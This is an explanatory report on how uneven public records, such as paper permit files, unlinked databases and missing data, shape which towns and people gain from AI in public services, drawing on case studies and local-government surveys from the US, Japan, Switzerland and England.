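# How unequal public records limit who benefits from AI

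## What AI needs from public records

Governments keep records of building permits, property sales, benefit claims, court cases and the pipes under their streets. Most uses of artificial intelligence (AI) in public services rely on these records. A program that answers questions about a permit has to find the permit, and a program that estimates which water pipes contain lead has to learn from records of pipes that crews have already dug up. *Data infrastructure* is the usual term for the records a public body holds, the systems that store them, and the standards, links and staff that make them usable. Its quality varies a great deal between towns, counties and agencies, and the benefits of AI may vary with it.

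Lock Haven, Pennsylvania, a city of 5,000 to 10,000 people, processed its permits on paper when it joined a pilot project funded by the US Department of Energy. *Advancing Local Code Enforcement Through Digital Transformation*, by Carr, Colker and colleagues, describes an office of one code official, one city planner and one project manager. The office handled 25 to 75 residential permits a year and left commercial permits to a third party. The city wanted to eliminate the paper, speed up the process and let staff enter data in the field.

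Permit staff in Bellevue, Washington, across the lake from Seattle, can put a customer's question to an AI assistant and get a draft answer with citations in under a minute. The assistant draws on the city code, map data, zoning rules, parcel information and permit history. In the City of Bellevue's *Transforming Bellevue's Permitting System* (2026), staff estimate that such tools saved them 152 hours in one month of summer 2026, or less than an hour for each of the nearly 200 people who use them.

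Bellevue and its vendor, the startup Govstream.ai, replayed 276 residential permit applications from 2025 through an assistant meant for applicants. Only 22% of the originals had arrived complete. The city and the vendor, which helped write up the test, calculated that 67% would have been complete with the assistant. No applicant used the tool in this back test, so the 67% presumably assumes that people would have supplied whatever the assistant flagged as missing.

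Even so, Lock Haven could not easily have run the same test. At its rate, the city would need between four and eleven years to issue 276 residential permits, and someone would then have to digitize the paper records. Bellevue also has an IT department, which helped launch the partnership, while Lock Haven has a staff of three.

### From paper to a record that stays current

AI systems can't use paper records until someone scans them or types them in. *Digitizing the Past*, by the infrastructure research group Aii, describes municipalities where residents have to ask staff to pull old permit files and are better off calling ahead. Dalton, Massachusetts, a town of about 6,300, was still exploring whether to digitize its records in 2026, according to *Dalton Considers Digitization of Records* on the local news site iBerkshires. The town hoped to organize its documents better and reduce physical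 storage.

A scanned record is *digitized*, meaning that a computer holds it, even if no program can yet read what is in the image. Staff can now copy the file, back it up and open it from home, which matters after a flood or a fire. They still cannot search the scans for every permit on one street since 1990. The International Code Council, which writes model building codes, makes a related distinction in its *Roadmap for Code Department Digitalization* (2025). It uses "digitization" for turning paper into files and "digitalization" for turning the work itself into a digital process, with web forms and software that tracks each application. Text-recognition software and newer AI models can pull words out of a scan, so the line between an image and usable data is less sharp than it was.

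A *structured* record stores its contents in defined fields, such as name, date and address, which a program can search, count and compare. This works only if the fields are consistent. Brantley (2025), in *Legacy Systems and Data Quality Challenges in AI Implementation*, a consultant's advice to local governments, suggests checking whether addresses follow one standard, whether staff enter dates the same way and whether different systems hold slightly different versions of the same record. The International Code Council's *Strategies for Filling Digitalization Gaps* warns that most departments digitize paper forms by copying them field by field, which carries over their clutter and misses a chance to collect information that could later support AI.

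*Record linkage* is the matching of records about the same person or place across different databases. Seattle's fire department and the University of Washington School of Medicine developed software that links 911 dispatch records to medical outcomes (Seattle Innovation & Performance, *March 2026 Updates*, 2026). A dispatch log records when an ambulance went out, and a medical file records what happened to the patient. Both are needed to work out which kinds of response go with better survival. Seattle has released the software for other emergency services to use, but a service that keeps its dispatch logs on paper would have no digital records to run it on.

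Someone also has to keep public records up to date. Even if a system finds the right person's record, a letter will go to the wrong house if the address is old. In *Between Hype and Reality*, an essay with Alicia Rouault, Chu (2026) argues that cities have treated improvements to services as "one-time capital projects" while their systems aged and their workforces shrank. A database that was good in 2015 may be poor now, and its users may see no sign of this on screen.

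Few places fit a single stage. In Westfield, New York, another of the pilot communities, one part-time code official handled permits through a mix of paper and digital systems. *Data modernization* is the general term for replacing paper, fax and ageing systems with current, standardized and connected ones. The International Code Council puts AI at the last of its four levels and does not expect a paper-based department to get there without the basics. It also says that a very small jurisdiction with few applications may need nothing beyond PDF forms and shared folders.

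### Three uses of AI, three sets of records

Public bodies use AI in ways that require quite different things of their files, and much confusion about "AI readiness" comes from treating these uses as the same.

A *predictive model* is a program that learns from past records to estimate something unknown, such as a household's risk or a pipe's material. It needs past local records with known outcomes. For pipes, that means a list of addresses, some facts about each (such as the year of construction) and, for a good number of them, the material that a crew found. A city can have many records and still lack the outcomes, which is one reason linking records across databases matters so much. In Seattle, the outcome was in someone else's database. Flint, Michigan, had its pipe records on index cards.

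Such a model makes two kinds of errors. A *false negative* is a case it should have flagged but didn't, and a *false positive* is a case it flagged wrongly. Gaps in the records can skew the rates of both. Statisticians call data *missing not at random* when the people or places without records differ systematically from those with them. If a water utility has good records mostly for newer houses, a model trained on those records may do badly on older houses.

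*Automated matching* requires live links between databases. To renew somebody's coverage without sending a form, a benefits agency has to check that person's income against current wage records. Much of this software follows fixed rules, and many people would not call it AI. This section includes it because agencies use it for the same kind of decision as AI, and because it also fails when the other database is missing, out of date or inaccessible.

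OECD's *Strengthening digital public infrastructure and data governance* (2026) describes the infrastructure that makes matching possible, including *core registries*, which are the official, trusted source for facts such as population or land ownership, and *data-sharing systems*, through which agencies exchange those facts. Together they allow the "once-only" principle, under which a person gives the government a piece of information one time and agencies reuse it. The OECD is an intergovernmental organization of mostly rich countries, and more than 80% of them now have a national data-sharing system. On average, though, only 63% of public institutions connect to their country's system.

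*General-purpose AI models*, such as those behind chatbots, learn from broad data, so a public body can use them without any local training records. A clerk in a town with only paper records can already use one to draft a letter, translate a notice or summarize a state regulation. Answering questions about local rules, such as whether a shed needs a permit, takes a little more because the model needs the text of the local code. Questions about a particular case take much more. If a resident asks why the city rejected her plans, a model without her file can only guess, and the guess may sound convincing. In its *Innovation Partnership with Govstream.ai*, the City of Bellevue addresses this problem in a general way by promising that every AI response will link to the data or code behind it. A city can make that promise only if it has the data to link to.

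All three uses also require *local validation*, which means testing a model on the records of the place that will use it. Buyers easily overlook this step. The City of Seattle did it in 2025 with CivCheck, a commercial tool that checks permit applications for missing documents and code violations. The company's employees entered old Seattle applications into the tool, and the city then gathered feedback from staff and outside stakeholders. A town without a usable archive could buy the same product but would have a much harder time finding out whether it worked there.

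### Why places hold such different records

Public records differ partly because agencies computerized separately. The OECD notes that institutions long ran their own systems in isolation and had little incentive to connect them. Law adds to the differences. The International Code Council points out that some jurisdictions must still keep physical records. Municipalities also adopt and enforce building codes in their own ways, which makes a common permitting platform hard to design. Many municipalities also depend on a *legacy system*, an old computer system that is still in use but hard to change or connect to others.

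Money and staff probably matter most for small places, whose building departments are generally short of both. Most US jurisdictions have fewer than 20,000 people, and Carr and colleagues find that departments in places under 25,000 often rely on one code official or a small team covering several roles. Scanning decades of old files adds to their work, and during the changeover the department may have to pay for both a warehouse and digital storage out of the same fees. Better-resourced cities such as Ann Arbor, Minneapolis and Portsmouth also had to put a lot of time and labor into getting their permit histories online, according to Aii.

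Software alone did not close the gap in the Department of Energy pilots. Carr and colleagues report that the small communities could not use all of the software's capabilities because nobody on staff had the technical skill. Vendors also sometimes cut back support, leaving a town to struggle on, switch to another product or return to its old system. This evidence comes from only four small communities. But the International Code Council, which led the project, develops permitting software itself and had no obvious reason to exaggerate the difficulties.

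### How far governments have got

The OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government* (2026) reports that 35 of the 36 national governments in its data use AI in at least one area. The share using it for internal processes rose from 70% in 2023 to 86% in 2025, and the share using it for public services rose from 67% to 75%. Far fewer use it for policymaking (36%) or oversight (33%). About 64% use generative AI, which produces text or images, most often to help civil servants draft and search.

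These numbers are easy to overinterpret. The United States and Germany did not take part, and the answers cover 2023 and 2024, which is old for data on AI. A country counts as a user if its government uses AI at all, so a national chatbot is enough to count it under public services. The numbers can't be used to determine whether a place like Lock Haven uses AI, and surveys of municipalities find large gaps by size.

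*Implementation challenges that hinder the strategic use of AI in government*, a chapter of the OECD's 2025 report *Governing with Artificial Intelligence*, finds data problems in nearly every function of government. Sometimes the records do not exist, or they exist only on paper, which is common in the courts. Sometimes they are incomplete, badly structured or mistyped. Often another agency has the data, but the rules forbid sharing, officials cannot interpret the rules, or approvals take months.

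The same chapter ranks skills gaps as the most common obstacle, ahead of data. It also cites a survey of UK officials by the software company SAS in which 67% named cost as a barrier, 63% skills and 57% legacy systems. These answers are opinions, which are weaker evidence than measurements of the obstacles' effects. They also overlap, since a department usually keeps an old system because it cannot afford a new one. The OECD observes that AI spreads fastest where data are available and processes are standardized. But countries with good records also tend to have money and trained staff, so this pattern does not show which of these makes AI spread faster.

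Adoption counts don't show who benefits from AI. Only 10 of the 36 countries report measuring any impact, financial or otherwise, from their uses of AI. Here, "benefit" means better or faster service to residents, so Bellevue's 152 hours are a benefit only if they improve service for people waiting for permits. Its other stated goals, 50% fewer resubmissions and faster building permits, are closer to that definition.

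It is hard to tell how much differences in records determine where AI can improve a public service, who benefits and who bears the errors. Staff, money and law may limit AI more than records do, and a town with perfect records might still have nobody to use them. Newer AI may also be shrinking the problem, since a model that can read scans and arrives already trained depends less on a town's archive than a predictive model does. Surveys can show that these factors occur together, but they are poor at separating their effects. Better evidence comes from cases where similar places differ mainly in their records, and from *natural experiments*, in which events or rules, rather than researchers, treat similar places differently.

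## Theory: how missing records could limit benefits and shift errors

Poor records could make the benefits of AI unequal in five ways. First, a place may get no tool. Second, it may import one that fits badly because it was built on another place's records. Third, a tool may work well for most people but return nothing for those without a file. Fourth, agencies hold more records about people who use public services, and so may flag them more often. Fifth, money may go to places with good data and widen the gap. These mechanisms can all operate at once, but they harm different people and would show up differently in the evidence.

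### Places without a tool

In the simplest case, a town keeps its permits or pipe records on paper, so it cannot connect them to a vendor's product or use them to train a predictive model. It keeps its old process while a city with better records gets a faster one. Nobody in the town is worse off than before, but the town falls behind the city.

In *Closing the Data Divide for a More Equitable U.S. Digital Economy*, Gillian Diebold (2022) of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that promotes the use of data, calls this kind of gap the "data divide". She defines it as the gap between people and communities with enough good data about them and those without. She argues that data differ from goods like electricity, where a government can close a gap by building more supply because one supplier's electricity is as good as another's. One patient's medical file is no use for treating another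 patient. By the same logic, a town can't replace its missing permit archive with a neighbor's.

Funding alone may not be enough to get records linked. According to Diebold, nearly every US state received federal funding to build a system linking students' records from early childhood to work, but only 17 states and the District of Columbia had a fully linked one as of 2017. The count is old and doesn't show why the other states lagged.

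Mitra, Sumona and colleagues (2026), in *From Knowledge to Legitimacy*, distinguish what an AI model for detecting disease outbreaks can do in a test from whether a health system in a poorer country is ready to use it. Remote clinics may still report on paper, internet connections are unreliable, and staff lack technical training. The researchers expect AI to be more feasible in places that already have a technological and organizational advantage. Their study reviews other work and reports no new measurements. It also treats these barriers as connected, so it is hard to tell how much records matter on their own.

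### Tools built on another place's records

A place without its own training records can buy a model that learned from someone else's. Whether this works depends on how similar the two places are. Catherine Tucker, an economist at MIT, uses a standard equation in *Algorithmic Exclusion* (2023) that helps to show what can go wrong:

Y = Xβ + ε

Y is the outcome to predict, such as whether a pipe contains lead. X is the facts about the case at hand, such as the age of the house. β is the weights the model learned from other cases, which a town gets when it imports the model. ε is the leftover error.

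Suppose a model learned in one city that houses built after 1950 rarely have lead pipes. If plumbers in another town went on installing lead until 1970, the model would produce false negatives for houses built there in those two decades, and families would go on drinking from the pipes. Checking the model against local records would reveal the problem, but the town lacks those records. The vendor's accuracy figure comes from other places, so the town might trust the model for years.

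Importing a model isn't always a mistake. An application without a signature is incomplete in any town, so a model that checks for signatures should work well in other towns. How much accuracy a model loses in a new town has to be measured.

An imported model may also have learned from the wrong outcome. *Toward AI Matching Policies in Homeless Services*, a 2025 interview study with policymakers, looks at AI that would match homeless people with housing. One interviewee pointed out that the records show when someone was housed but rarely whether the placement was a good one. A model trained on these records would learn which placements happened but not which ones worked, and a second city that bought the model would import the same flaw.

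### People without records

Tucker is mainly concerned with gaps in X, the facts about the person being assessed. She introduced the term *algorithmic exclusion* for cases where a program can't make a prediction about someone because it lacks data about them. Most work on algorithmic bias concerns β, which can reflect past discrimination or an unbalanced training set. Exclusion can happen even when β is sound, because X is missing.

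*Artificial intelligence and algorithmic exclusion* (Tucker, 2025) gives the example of a program that screens loan applications. Applicants without a credit history, formal employment records or a stable address may never reach the stage at which the program makes a decision, in which case it produces no judgment about them rather than a wrong one.

A file can be empty because the person rarely does anything that leaves a record, or because the records exist but nobody can link them. Programs link records by a "key" such as a name, address or phone number. Tucker notes that the poorest US households often move, sometimes in and out of shelters, which makes an address a worse key for them. People also change phone numbers, and clerks misspell names. A benefits agency that matches wage records by name and address would presumably lose track of the same people.

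One study that Tucker describes asked 14 commercial data brokers to predict the age and gender of people from a panel of 35,000. One broker had predictions for 14,342 people, while eight had them for fewer than 600. These are advertising data, so they are weak evidence of how often public agencies find no record, but they show that even firms whose business is collecting personal data have large gaps.

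Statisticians often fill gaps by *imputation*, which means estimating a missing value from similar cases. This works if a person's file lacks one field, but not if the person has no file. Tucker reports that many commercial systems don't attempt imputation and instead return no prediction.

Missing records can also put whole groups at a disadvantage. Some aid programs in poor countries choose recipients from mobile phone data. *AllotNet* (2026), a paper on aid allocation, cites figures showing that 53% of women in Togo own a phone, compared with 79% of men. A program that relies on phone data would therefore miss more women than men, however good its model.

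Norway's public services offer one of the better test cases because the country's records are good. Since 1998 its welfare agency has paid child benefit automatically when a newborn enters the national resident register. Larsson and Haldar (2021) report in *Can Computers Automate Welfare?* that 36,583 people received the benefit this way in 2019, while 16,840 (31.5%) got it only after applying by hand. The manual applicants included foreign workers, single parents entitled to a higher rate and families in which the father had children from an earlier relationship. They waited longer and often had to apply several times. Larsson (2020) found in *Digitization or equality* that people on low incomes disproportionately had to apply by hand.

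In most of these cases, though, the register contained the necessary data. The agency left the families out because it was unsure of their eligibility and wanted to avoid paying people by mistake. Larsson and Haldar describe this as a "trilemma" in which an automatic benefit can't at once reach everyone eligible, rarely pay the wrong person, and follow rules written without regard to what a computer can check. So caution about errors can exclude people even where records are good.

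When Indiana automated welfare decisions without first digitizing its old records, the burden fell on recipients. Virginia Eubanks, a political scientist, describes the case in Scientific American's *Algorithms Designed to Fight Poverty Can Actually Make It Worse*. Around the end of 2006, the state signed a $1.16 billion contract to automate and privatize decisions about who could receive welfare. It failed to digitize decades of paperwork, so recipients had to submit all their documents again. Over three years there were one million denials, 54% more than in the previous three. It isn't clear how many of these came from missing documents, because the state also moved caseworkers to call centers and pushed people to apply online, though nearly half of low-income families had no internet access.

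### Why the reason for a gap matters

The harm missing records cause depends partly on why they are missing. A water utility can illustrate the three standard cases that Bhatti, Sandrock and Nienkemper-Swanepoel (2025) describe in *The influence of missing data mechanisms and simple missing data handling techniques*.

If a flood destroys a random tenth of the utility's record cards, the data are *missing completely at random*, and the remaining cards are a smaller but fair sample. If the utility kept fewer cards for one district, but those it kept are typical of that district, the data are *missing at random*. The name is confusing because the gap has a pattern, but the utility knows which district each house is in, so it can correct for the gap by giving that district's cards extra weight.

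Strictly, data are *missing not at random* when the chance that a record is missing depends on the missing fact itself, though people often use the phrase more loosely. If landlords who knew they had lead pipes tended not to report them, houses without a record would be more likely to have lead pipes than houses with one, even among houses of the same age in the same district. No calculation on the existing records could reveal this, so someone would have to dig to check the pipes.

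Bhatti and colleagues found that the type of gap may matter less than expected. They deleted values from three widely used datasets on credit, criminal justice and income, in at most two fields at a time, following each of the three patterns. They then trained several kinds of model and compared how the models treated a privileged and an unprivileged group. The pattern of missing data had no significant effect on fairness, and discarding incomplete records gave the fairest results on average.

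That last result is less reassuring for a public service. A benefits office that discarded incomplete records would be dropping applicants, and a fairness score calculated on the remaining applicants would not count those dropped. The experiment also removed a few fields from otherwise complete files, whereas Tucker worries about people with no file. A more theoretical paper, *The Importance of Modeling Data Missingness in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), concludes that the reasons for missing data do matter. It argues that many methods for making models fair assume training data without such gaps, and that this assumption mostly fails in practice.

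### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. Two counties each have 10,000 people who are eligible for a benefit. Each county uses a program that looks for eligible people in its records and enrolls them. The share of eligible people it reaches is:

share reached = deployed (0 or 1) × share with usable records × share judged correctly

| | Deployed | Share with usable records | Share judged correctly | Share reached | Result of a test on people with records |
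| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| County A | 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 90% | 95% |
| County B | 1 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 45% | 90% |

County A misses 975 people, while County B misses 5,500, of whom 5,000 have no usable record. A county without the program would have a zero in the first column and reach nobody this way, however good its records were.

An auditor who tests the program only on people with records will report that it is right 95% of the time in County A and 90% of the time in County B. Many officials would probably accept that five-point gap. The share of people reached differs by 45 points, but the auditor can't detect this because the program makes no predictions for the 5,000 people without records.

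Tucker thinks real audits have this weakness. Only one of the twelve components in one proposed standard for auditing algorithms concerned input data, and it covered whether the data were representative but not whether they were missing. She proposes that laws on AI bias name exclusion as a harm and that audits report who lacks the necessary data. She expects this reporting to be cheap, since a program can easily log a blank field.

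That seems right for applicants whose files are incomplete. It works less well for a program that starts from its own database, as Norway's does, because people missing from the database leave nothing to log. County B would need an outside estimate of how many of its residents are eligible, perhaps from a census survey, and such surveys miss people too.

### People with more records than others

The example counts only people who miss out on a benefit. When an agency uses records to decide whom to investigate, having more records can harm a person. Eubanks makes this argument about the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, introduced in 2016 to help staff decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. The tool draws on a county data warehouse that combines records from jails, mental health services, public benefits, schools and other programs.

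Eubanks argues that parents who turn to public services for help with child care or addiction leave records in the county's data warehouse, while wealthier parents who hire a nanny or pay a private doctor do not. A model trained on these records can treat the use of public help as a sign of danger, so poor families get higher scores and more investigations. If she is right, the false positives fall mostly on poor parents and the false negatives on children in wealthier families, whose abuse the county may miss.

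She also objects to what the tool predicts. Deaths and near-deaths of children were too rare to train a model on, so the designers used placement in foster care within two years. The agency and the courts decide on placement, so the model may learn the agency's habits as well as the actual risks. And if parents avoid public services because they fear a high score, the added stress could lead to the neglect the tool is meant to prevent.

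A senior county official told Eubanks (2018), "We definitely oversample the poor," but maintained that the data could still help protect children. Oversampling alone does not show that the scores are wrong. A record can lower a score as well as raise it, and by Eubanks's own reading of the county's figures, receiving public services raised the score for 55% of families but not for the other 45%. A higher score is also not necessarily wrong, since poverty may go with real risks to children. Audits of such tools would need to test whether the extra flags are errors.

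### Money that follows data

Governments often send money where they have counted a need. A place that has not recorded its need then appears to need less and gets less money. That leaves it with less to spend on record-keeping, so it may look even less needy the next time.

Tucker recounts that Boston developed an app, Street Bump, that used the sensors in residents' phones to find potholes as they drove. Poorer residents were less likely to have smartphones and large data plans, so the app would have collected less data on their streets, and repairs could have gone to richer areas. The city solved this by having only its own employees collect the data.

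Diebold notes that the US census undercounts American Indians and Alaska Natives, and links this to insufficient funding for broadband on reservations. Tucker discusses Tiberius, the program that the US government used to allocate early COVID-19 vaccines based on a 2018 census survey. She cites undercounts of 3.3% for Black Americans and 4.5% for Hispanic Americans, but these are from the 2020 census. If the 2018 survey had similar errors, their effect on doses was probably small. Local records with gaps like County B's would distort an allocation far more. This could happen if money for replacing lead pipes depends on the pipes that utilities have found.

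Funders could direct grants to the places with the worst records rather than those with good data, and some programs do pay for data modernization. So whether the gap widens depends heavily on the funding formula.

### Four objections

Lacking records can protect people. Tucker acknowledges that her argument assumes a system meant to help the people it makes predictions about. She notes that US immigration authorities use software to find undocumented immigrants, and that federal officials have tried to use housing data to identify public housing residents who live with undocumented immigrants. She also writes that unusual names and frequent moves saved many Roma and Sinti people from the Nazis. Albert and Delano (2022), in *Algorithmic Exclusion*, a chapter with the same title as Tucker's paper, argue that whether including everyone should be the goal depends on who benefits from the technology.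 Missing records can also protect people from bad automation, since a state that had kept using paper would have avoided Indiana's experiment.

This objection counts against the Center for Data Innovation's preferred remedy. In *Digital Equity 2.0*, Diebold and Castro (2023) argue that governments should let data-driven technologies spread while working to widen access, rather than hold them back until they are fair to everyone. Their model is broadband, which about 65% of US households subscribed to in 2010 and 90% in 2019. They want governments to collect more data and drop "data minimization" rules, which limit collection to what a specific purpose requires.

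Technology companies would gain from such changes, and some of these companies help fund the Center's parent organization, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation. ITIF's *Our Supporters* page lists Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft among those that gave more than $10,000 in the past fiscal year. This doesn't make the diagnosis wrong, and Tucker, who has also consulted for many technology companies, shares much of it. But the broadband comparison fits poorly with Diebold's own point that data are unlike other goods. More cable gives everyone roughly the same service, while more data about a household can help it or expose it. A thin file helps someone who faces an investigation and hurts someone who needs a benefit renewed, and the same records can be used for both investigations and renewals.

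Another objection is that the worked example uses the wrong baseline. Without the program, people would apply on paper, and that process also misses some eligible people. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 70% of eligible people in each county used to get the benefit on paper, and that people without usable records can still apply that way with the same success rate. The share of eligible people who get the benefit then rises from 70% to about 94% in County A and to 80% in County B. Both counties are better off, but a 14-point gap has opened between them. If County B closes its paper office to save money, however, its share falls from 70% to 45%.

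So missing records can produce inequality with or without harm, depending on what happens to the people the program can't handle. The 70% is probably too high for people without records, since a person with no stable address is likely to struggle with paper forms too. Larsson and Haldar criticize Norway's system but accept that automation can still improve on what came before.

One objection is that bad records may be only a symptom of a lack of staff and money. A town with no budget has no IT staff, and without IT staff it stays on paper. Digitizing its files for free would not give it anyone to choose a tool, test it or act on its output, as the small communities in the Department of Energy pilots found with their permitting software. Diebold lists a lack of resources, political pressure and legal obstacles among the causes of the data divide. The Norwegian agency had most of the data and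 still chose not to automate, which also supports the objection. If the objection is right, spending on records first would mostly waste money.

A lack of money may also harm a place partly by worsening its records. If so, fixing the records would still help. To find out how much, we would need to know what happens when records improve but the budget doesn't.

General-purpose AI models might make much of the theory out of date. They need no local training records and can read scans, old index cards and free text, so they can use files that earlier programs could not. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026), a paper on child welfare in Canada, cites earlier research showing that caseworkers' notes contain critical information about a family's situation that could support decision-making tools. A model can also create a missing record by interviewing an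 applicant or reading a photo of a pay stub. On this view, a one-person office with bad files might gain more from AI than a large city that already has good software.

This seems strong against the first two mechanisms, in which a place has no tool or a badly fitting one. It is weaker where the system needs a fact that is neither in the files nor known to the applicant, or legal permission to check another agency's database. Asking people for documents also puts work back on them, as Indiana did. And a town still has to find out whether the model is right, although having staff check a few hundred cases by hand might be enough.

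### What each view predicts

All of these views predict that large, rich cities will use more AI than small, poor towns, so that pattern can't distinguish between them. Their other predictions differ:

| View | What should happen | What would count against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Records are the main limit | Among places with similar budgets and staff, those with better records use more AI and reach more people. Improving records helps even if nothing else changes. | Places digitize and link their records, and little changes. |
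| Staff, money and law are the main limits | The effect of records mostly disappears in comparisons of similar places. Extra staff or a change in the rules helps even where records stay the same. | Well-funded places with bad records still do badly. |
| Newer AI is closing the gap | Towns with poor records catch up, starting with drafting and document reading. General-purpose models do nearly as well without local training data as local models do with it. | The models perform well on complete files but still fail where files are missing or unlinked. |
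| Missing records often protect people | Places or groups with thin files face fewer wrong investigations and fewer wrongful denials. | People with thin files lose benefits more often, with no offsetting gain. |

Each mechanism implies a narrower prediction. If imported models are a problem, a model's accuracy should fall when it is used in a new place, and fall further the more that place differs from the original. If exclusion is the problem, a tool should perform well on people with records but reach far fewer people than are eligible. If Eubanks is right, families who use public services more should get more false positives than families with the same actual risk who use them less. And if funding follows data, it should track recorded need more closely than the need that later inspections find.

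## Surveys of towns, cities and councils

Surveys of local government find that large places use more AI than small ones, as every view in the last section predicts. It is much harder to tell from these surveys whether small places lag because of their records or because they have fewer staff, less money and more legal worries. The next section covers surveys of health departments.

### Large and small places

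In 2026, the Whitburn Center for Governance and Policy Research at the University of Wisconsin Oshkosh emailed a survey about AI to 579 Wisconsin cities and villages, and 92 (16%) replied. According to WisBusiness' *Local government leaders report limited AI usage* (2026), 16% of respondents used AI frequently, 49% occasionally, 21% rarely and 13% never. Places that used it at least occasionally averaged 7,403 residents, compared with 2,279 for the rest.

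A single large city could change these averages considerably. About 60 places fall in the group that uses AI more, and their average implies a total of some 444,000 residents. Milwaukee alone has more people than that, so it can't be among them. Adding a city of 100,000 would raise the group's average by about 1,700. The center also did not survey Wisconsin's more than 1,200 towns, which are a separate and mostly rural kind of local government. The direction of the difference is believable, but its size is unreliable.

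Japan has far better data because its central government asks every local government about AI each year, and in 2025 all 1,788 answered. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *自治体における生成AI導入状況* ("The state of generative AI adoption in local governments", 2026) counts the local governments that had adopted generative AI by October 31, 2025. The figures for earlier years come from the 2024 and 2025 editions.

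| Share that had adopted generative AI | December 2023 | December 2024 | October 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prefectures (47) | 51% | 87% | 100% |
| Designated cities, which are large cities with extra powers (20) | 40% | 90% | 100% |
| Other municipalities (1,721) | 9% | 30% | 46% |

The gap between the prefectures and the ordinary municipalities was 42 points in 2023, 57 in 2024 and 54 in 2025. It will probably shrink, since the prefectures can't go above 100%. Generative AI may also be reaching places that earlier AI did not. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *自治体におけるAI・RPA活用促進* (2026), a companion report on other AI and on software that automates clerical steps, finds 107 local governments with generative AI and neither of the older technologies. Another 466, about a quarter of all local governments, had none of the three.

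Even a complete count has problems. The category "other municipalities" ranges from small villages to Nerima, a Tokyo ward of 746,000 people, so it is only a rough guide to size. The ministry counts a generative tool only if the whole organization has adopted it as policy, so it misses clerks who use free chatbots on their own. A tool can also move between categories. Yamagata Prefecture went from user to non-user of older AI in a year, apparently because its transcription software had gained generative features and the prefecture now reported it in the generative AI survey.

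### The towns that surveys miss

The United States has no comparable count. The International City/County Management Association (ICMA), a professional body for local government managers, collected 635 replies in April and May 2024 to a survey that is now mostly of historical interest. ICMA's *Artificial Intelligence in Local Government* reports that 48% of respondents considered AI a low priority and 51% picked none of the uses listed.

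Sources conflict on how many of those replies came from small towns. In Route Fifty's *While Washington talks AI, 16,000 small towns are on their own*, Alton Henley, a business dean at a Maryland college, writes that only 12 came from places with under 5,000 people, and that 92% of those 12 reported using AI. But ICMA's summary puts 10% of respondents, or about 60, in places with fewer than 2,500 people. The two figures can't both be right, since every place under 2,500 is also under 5,000. Some respondents skipped questions, but this could explain the difference only if more than 500 of the 635 had left out their population.

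Henley's article doesn't explain where the 12 comes from. ICMA ran the survey, so its figure is the better one to use, and the 92% is best ignored. (The 16,000 in the headline also looks too high, since the article's own breakdown adds up to about 14,000 municipalities under 5,000 people.)

Henley's broader point still holds after the correction. By his count, more than half of US municipalities have fewer than 1,000 people, so places under 2,500 are badly underrepresented when they make up 10% of replies. He explains that professional associations mostly survey their members, but most small towns don't belong to one and many have no manager to fill in a questionnaire.

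Some researchers have surveyed smaller places. *AI Reached Local Governments Before Policy Did* (Silva, Schwanke and Ruff, 2026) describes 35 replies from Pennsylvania, mostly from senior staff in townships and boroughs of 5,000 to 20,000 people. Two-thirds used generative AI for work at least monthly, and more than a quarter used free personal accounts for it. The researchers call the sample small and self-selected. Its municipalities also tend to be larger than is typical for Pennsylvania, where nearly 90% have fewer than 10,000 people.

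Croce and Siddiki, in *What Municipalities Really Want*, surveyed 52 municipal leaders in New York State, a large share of them from rural towns and villages. *New Research*, a summary by the New York State Association of Counties, reports that a third already used AI tools in municipal operations. The difference from Pennsylvania's two-thirds may have more to do with the question than the place, because the New York survey asked about the government's operations and the Pennsylvania survey asked about the respondent's own work.

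People who are interested in AI are probably more likely to answer a survey about it, so most of these numbers are likely too high. The bias should be worst in the smallest places. A town with nobody to answer a survey probably also has nobody to buy software or sort out its files, so the true gap between large and small places is likely wider than the surveys show.

### Assistants spread, analysis mostly doesn't

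Across countries, governments have mostly adopted AI that drafts, summarizes and transcribes. Among Wisconsin municipalities that used AI, 58% used only internal, general-purpose tools for tasks such as drafting emails, and 13% had a public-facing application such as a chatbot. Only 2%, or one or two municipalities, used AI on large, complex problems with big data.

Pedron, Zimmermann and Baldauf (2026), in *AI Adoption and Capability Gaps in Swiss Public Administration*, found much the same pattern in larger, better-equipped places. In September and October 2025 they invited 145 municipalities with at least 10,000 residents and 35 administrations of cantons, Switzerland's equivalent of states, to take part in a survey. Twenty-one municipalities (14%) and 13 cantonal administrations (37%) responded. For internal work, 11 of the 21 municipalities used generative AI, three used AI to analyze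 documents and one used it to support decisions. None of the 13 cantonal administrations used AI to support decisions.

Analytical uses were a little more common in services for the public, where seven municipalities used AI to spot anomalies in the information people entered and five used it to forecast processing times. Twelve municipalities intended to introduce document analysis in the near term and eight decision support, though such plans are often delayed. The researchers describe their findings as only indicative, because they received so few replies.

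The Local Government Association, which represents councils in England, based its *State of the Sector* report (2025) on responses from 104 of 317 councils (33%). It reused about 31 of those responses unchanged from an earlier survey, so some of the data was already old when the report came out. Of the 99 councils using or exploring AI, 83% had taken up generative AI, but only 20% had taken up predictive AI, such as a program that suggests a care pathway for an adult. More of these councils had seen benefits for staff productivity (36%) than for the people using their services (18%) or for decision-making (12%).

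The Japanese figures are the most detailed. The most common use of generative AI is drafting ceremonial greetings, with 1,292 mentions, followed by summarizing minutes, with 1,131. Analyzing or classifying data had 560. A government with several tools can apparently be counted more than once. Only 390 tools were customized, while 1,353 were not. Most of the 390 retrieve passages from the government's own documents before answering, usually manuals, assembly minutes and laws. Records of residents' inquiries were among the least used.

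One would expect this pattern if records were the main limit. Drafting tools need no local records and would spread everywhere, while predictive tools need them and would stay in places with good records.

Other factors could explain the same pattern, however. Predictive tools need staff who can check them, and they raise harder legal questions because they affect decisions about individuals. They are also less useful in small places. Lock Haven's 25 to 75 residential permits a year would be too few to justify a predictive model even if its archive were perfect.

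Around 18 of the 21 Swiss municipalities rated the digitalization of their internal processes as medium or high, but only one used AI to support decisions. (The figure of 18 is approximate because the published counts add up to 22.) Going digital is therefore not enough, which somewhat weakens the case that poor records limit the use of AI. However, digital processes do not guarantee structured records that a model can learn from.

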